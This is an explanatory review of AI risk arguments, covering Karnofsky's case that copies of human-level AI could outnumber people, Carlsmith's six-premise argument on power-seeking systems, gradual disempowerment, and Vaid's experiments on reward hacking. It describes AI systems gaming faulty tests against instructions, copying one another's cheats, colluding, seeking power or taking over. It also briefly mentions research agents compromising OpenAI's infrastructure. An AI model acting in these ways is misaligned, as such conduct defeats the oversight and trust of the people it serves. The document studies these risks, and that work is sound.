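Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Fodor had made a similar complaint about Bostrom's book. Müller and Cannon focused on the conflict between the intelligence explosion and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. They think an AI that escapes our control must have general intelligence, the broad kind people have, which includes the ability to consider whether a goal is worth pursuing. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

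If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. If they use it in the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false. A machine with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't become superintelligent in the way the argument requires, while a machine with general intelligence might question an absurd goal and drop it, as Fodor also thought. Müller and Cannon accept that a merely instrumental AI could do serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

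Defenders can use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. AI research consists of finding means to an end, and Chalmers showed that an intelligence explosion needs only an ability that amplifies itself and increases other useful abilities. A machine skilled at programming, planning and predicting people's behavior would be dangerous even if it could not reflect on its purposes. This reply works if those skills can grow without the machine also gaining the capacity to reflect.

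They can also accept the general sense and deny that reflection would help. An AI might understand every argument against its goal and still keep it, because it would judge the arguments by what it already cared about. Leonard Dung argued along these lines in 2024, against the idea that a superintelligence must be moral. Müller and Cannon's objection works only if reflection changes a mind's goals in a direction that is good for us, and they have given little reason to expect either the change or the direction. Their objection does expose a gap in the risk argument, since nobody has shown that goals stay fixed as a mind gets better at thinking about them.

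Recent systems make the instrumental reading less necessary. The agents that now help with AI research are general models that can discuss ethics at length, yet some of them compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. This one incident shows that being able to discuss ethics doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though it can't show what goals a far better mind would have.

Müller and Cannon's objection is weakest against a speed superintelligence. Such a mind would have human-like general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and thousands of years to do so. But people have always had that ability, and it did not stop Stalin from pursuing terrible goals.

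## Risk arguments that need only speed and numbers

Several writers think AI could end human control of the future even if no machine ever thinks better than a capable person. They think it could happen in much the same way that Stalin did his damage, with an ordinary mind and a very large organisation of other ordinary minds.

### Outnumbered by equals

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed that AI systems with roughly human skills had, for whatever reason, joined forces against humanity, and considered only whether they could win. Bostrom's cognitive superpowers would help them, but Karnofsky thought they could win without any, by outnumbering us.

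Developers need far more computing to train a model than to run it, so the machines that trained a model can run a great many instances of it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that a system as able as a person working remotely would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing that trained it could then run one copy for

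10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years. Equivalently, it could run 317 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The figure is conservative in some ways. Copies don't sleep, so at human speed 317 million of them would do as much work in a year as 1.4 billion people working 2,000 hours each. If the training took three months, the machines used for it could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once. Karnofsky added that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

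He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. None of these people would be cleverer than the best of us, but he thought we would be right to worry.

Karnofsky used "superintelligence" to mean abilities vastly beyond ours, which his copies lack, so by his definition the argument does not involve superintelligence. But 317 million well-organised experts would far exceed any existing company or scientific field, so they could count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition.

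### The count in 2026

Karnofsky imagined his system arriving around 2036, but researchers can already compare his figures with real hardware. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies of Karnofsky's system, so the whole stock could run about 150 million. Training the system would have taken all those chips more than two years at full speed, so nobody could have built it then.

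OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. If its computing power kept quadrupling every year, OpenAI would have enough by early 2029 to complete Karnofsky's training run in three months.

These are peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, instead starts from the amount of text models produce, and estimates that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5's output would match the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which makes its output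 equal to that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a middle estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The same figures can be used to check Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run each copy. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. Keeping up with a person on the software tasks would therefore take between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range, so he probably didn't underestimate the computation needed.

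Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could together produce at least 500 million tokens a second from a large open model, even with the very long inputs that agents use. That is 43 trillion tokens a day, or the work of 5 million to 54 million people at GPT-5's rates. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, which would raise the range to 18 million to 184 million people by the end of 2026.

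Hardware could therefore already support tens of millions of workers, and hundreds of millions within a few years. The term "worker" is the weaker part of the comparison, because Epoch AI counted only tasks that AI could do, and many jobs include some that it couldn't. Karnofsky's argument requires AI to come close to human quality, though not exceed it, across nearly everything a person can do at a computer.

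### Carlsmith's six premises

Karnofsky set aside the question of why AI systems would turn against people. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had already proposed a reason in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He focused on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Their models are good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

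His argument covers the period up to 2070, and he gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look worth deploying | 40% |
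| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The premises don't include superintelligence. Carlsmith wrote that his first property doesn't require superintelligence, AGI or even human-level AI, and that an APS system can consist of many smaller systems. He also didn't assume an intelligence explosion or that one system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He pointed out that no single person rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in it. Many competing AI systems could similarly leave humans without a say.

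Numbers matter to the fourth premise because small risks add up. If 1,000 independent deployments each had a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. In the same way, a thousand tries can solve a problem that a single try almost never solves.

Quality still plays some part in these arguments. A team of fast copies might outperform the best human scientist through speed and numbers alone, but it is harder to see how they would outperform the most persuasive person in a single conversation. Carlsmith illustrates his argument with a laboratory that breeds chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, whose help with vaccines and elections people then find impossible to refuse. That example depends on better minds, though his premises don't. He also warns that a system can beat the best individual and still lose to a well-equipped human group. If machines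 can't be better in kind, the fifth premise is weakened most.

### Losing influence without a fight

Karnofsky and Carlsmith describe AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. Companies, governments and audiences would choose machines over people for one role after another because machines were more convenient.

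Economies and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't work without people. In the United States, payments for labour equal about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. A government funded by taxes on workers also has reasons to listen to them, and it would have fewer if its taxes came from AI companies instead.

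A machine that is cheaper than a worker and good enough at the job can replace the worker without being better at it. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. A company needs years to train another engineer but can copy a model as soon as it has the chips. Firms that insisted on human staff or close human supervision would lose business to those that didn't. Once people expected machines to take over a profession, fewer would train for it, which would make employers even more dependent on the machines.

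Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 12%, they receive 120 units. They are twice as rich but have much less influence over what the economy produces. If their share then falls to 3%, they receive 30 units, half of what they started with. Competition from AI companies for land and energy could raise prices and make them poorer still. People might welcome the first stage without noticing that they were losing the means to prevent the second.

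*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because voters with falling incomes tend to demand limits and would have years to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing policy and opinion, so people would lose political power along with economic power. The number of chips can't settle whether voters would keep enough power to impose limits.

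Of the well-known risk arguments, this one depends least on AI being qualitatively smarter than humans. It also doesn't require AI systems to have bad goals, so its supporters conclude that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the harm.

### Who controls the hardware

An obvious difficulty with Karnofsky's scenario is that people could switch the machines off. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption. Shared among 150 million copies, that is 67 watts each, so 317 million copies would need about 21 gigawatts, too much for anyone to overlook. Carlsmith adds that chip factories cost billions of dollars and that much scientific work needs laboratories, staff and physical experiments.

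Karnofsky replies that people would supply most of this themselves, because it would be profitable. AI might run a large part of the economy, including robots and military equipment, and people couldn't switch it off without losing whatever depended on it. He also thinks that a modest amount of protected property could house a huge population of copies. Going by the power figures, however, a site that drew 100 megawatts could run only about 1.5 million copies, roughly as many as a very large company has employees but far too few to rival humanity.

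Allowing only a few copies to run would not solve the problem if the chips still existed, because a few copies with access to idle hardware could soon become many. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

People would also have AI systems of their own. Carlsmith expects future defences to be much stronger than today's, partly because AI would help to run them. The current distribution of chips supports this. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents were about 11% of the world's total, so if every instance at OpenAI turned hostile, the rest of the world would still have nearly eight times as much hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same general point but warns that this could change within a few years. The world's stock tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled,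 and if both rates continued, OpenAI would have nearly half of it by the end of 2030. OpenAI's stock may not keep quadrupling, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year. Anthropic's was growing fourfold.

Karnofsky thinks a balance between companies would not help if AI systems everywhere had goals unlike ours and were willing to work together. In that case, only the total number of AI systems and their resources would matter. But this argument depends on the assumption that a defender's AI would side with the attacker's.

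### Whether copies would act together

Bostrom expected a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid the conflicts that weaken human groups. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues likewise suggest that instances of one model may be less at odds with one another. Carlsmith thinks that copies might coordinate much better than people do.

Identical programs can have different goals, however. If two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a house, the buyer's copy tries to lower the price and the seller's copy tries to raise it. Copies would be natural allies only if their training had given them a shared goal for the world, such as the survival of a particular company. Even willing allies have to spend effort on coordination, and teams of agents on a fixed budget often did worse than a single agent.

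Copies would also have the same flaws. This could help defenders, since a weakness they found in one copy would probably exist in all of them. But it also makes rare failures much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given week. If their failures are independent, about ten will misbehave, and the chance that 30 or more will is less than one in a million. If their failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that none will misbehave and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but only in the first would there be well-behaved instances to report the ones that misbehave.

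Carlsmith notes that this kind of correlation can extend across companies. If the usual training methods all left the same problem unsolved, systems from rival developers could have the same flaw. This is the best support for Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power, although systems that share a flaw would not necessarily be allies.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each beforehand. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty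 test.

Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of them cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each member's earlier code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When that sentence was removed, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated, and when it was given to agents working alone, 30 of 68 did.

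In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and used three OpenAI models.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or the record may have shown them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Both probably played a part, since agents copied rejected cheats too, but copied accepted ones far more often.

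Vaid's largest test used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

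It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the setting.

The agents in these experiments were not plotting against anyone. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one broken test, so the results can't show how often such habits arise in ordinary use. They do undermine the common safety assumption that a model that behaves well alone will behave well in a group. In one condition 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated and in another 94% did, though the model itself was the same.

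### Abilities that belong to a network

Groups may also have abilities that their members lack. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as AI able to do any task that people routinely do. They argue that it may first appear in a network of less capable agents, which they call patchwork AGI. In their example, four agents with different skills produce a financial report that none of them could write alone.

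Suppose a job has two steps. One agent succeeds at the first step 95% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another agent has the reverse success rates. Either agent working alone would finish the job about 9.5% of the time. If each did the step it was good at, they would finish it about 90% of the time. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would conclude that neither posed much risk on this job.

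Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect such networks. The strongest general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use many cheaper specialists and software that directs work to the right one. A better way of distributing the work could then make the network more capable quite suddenly, without anyone training a new model.

So far, though, teams of agents have outperformed single agents mainly on work that is easy to divide. Single general models have improved so quickly that AGI may not appear first in a network of weaker ones. The point about testing still holds, because people also connect strong models to one another.

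Checking every combination would be impossible. With 20 kinds of agent, there are 6,175 possible teams of two, three or four different kinds, even without counting the ways their members could communicate. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can do, and looking for clusters of agents that work together persistently. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up their hypothesis, says that verifying each agent is safe doesn't ensure that the whole system is. It acknowledges that its own design, which monitors agents and pairs of agents, can't detect a larger group that is becoming generally capable.

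Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks. People can't easily inspect what happens inside one powerful mind, but they can record, limit and charge for exchanges between agents. Their plan includes rules for a market where agents trade services, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. They acknowledge that safer agents might cost more to run and, unless the rules rewarded safety, lose business to careless ones.

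Vaid's experiments give some support to governing the exchanges. In teams whose record carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.
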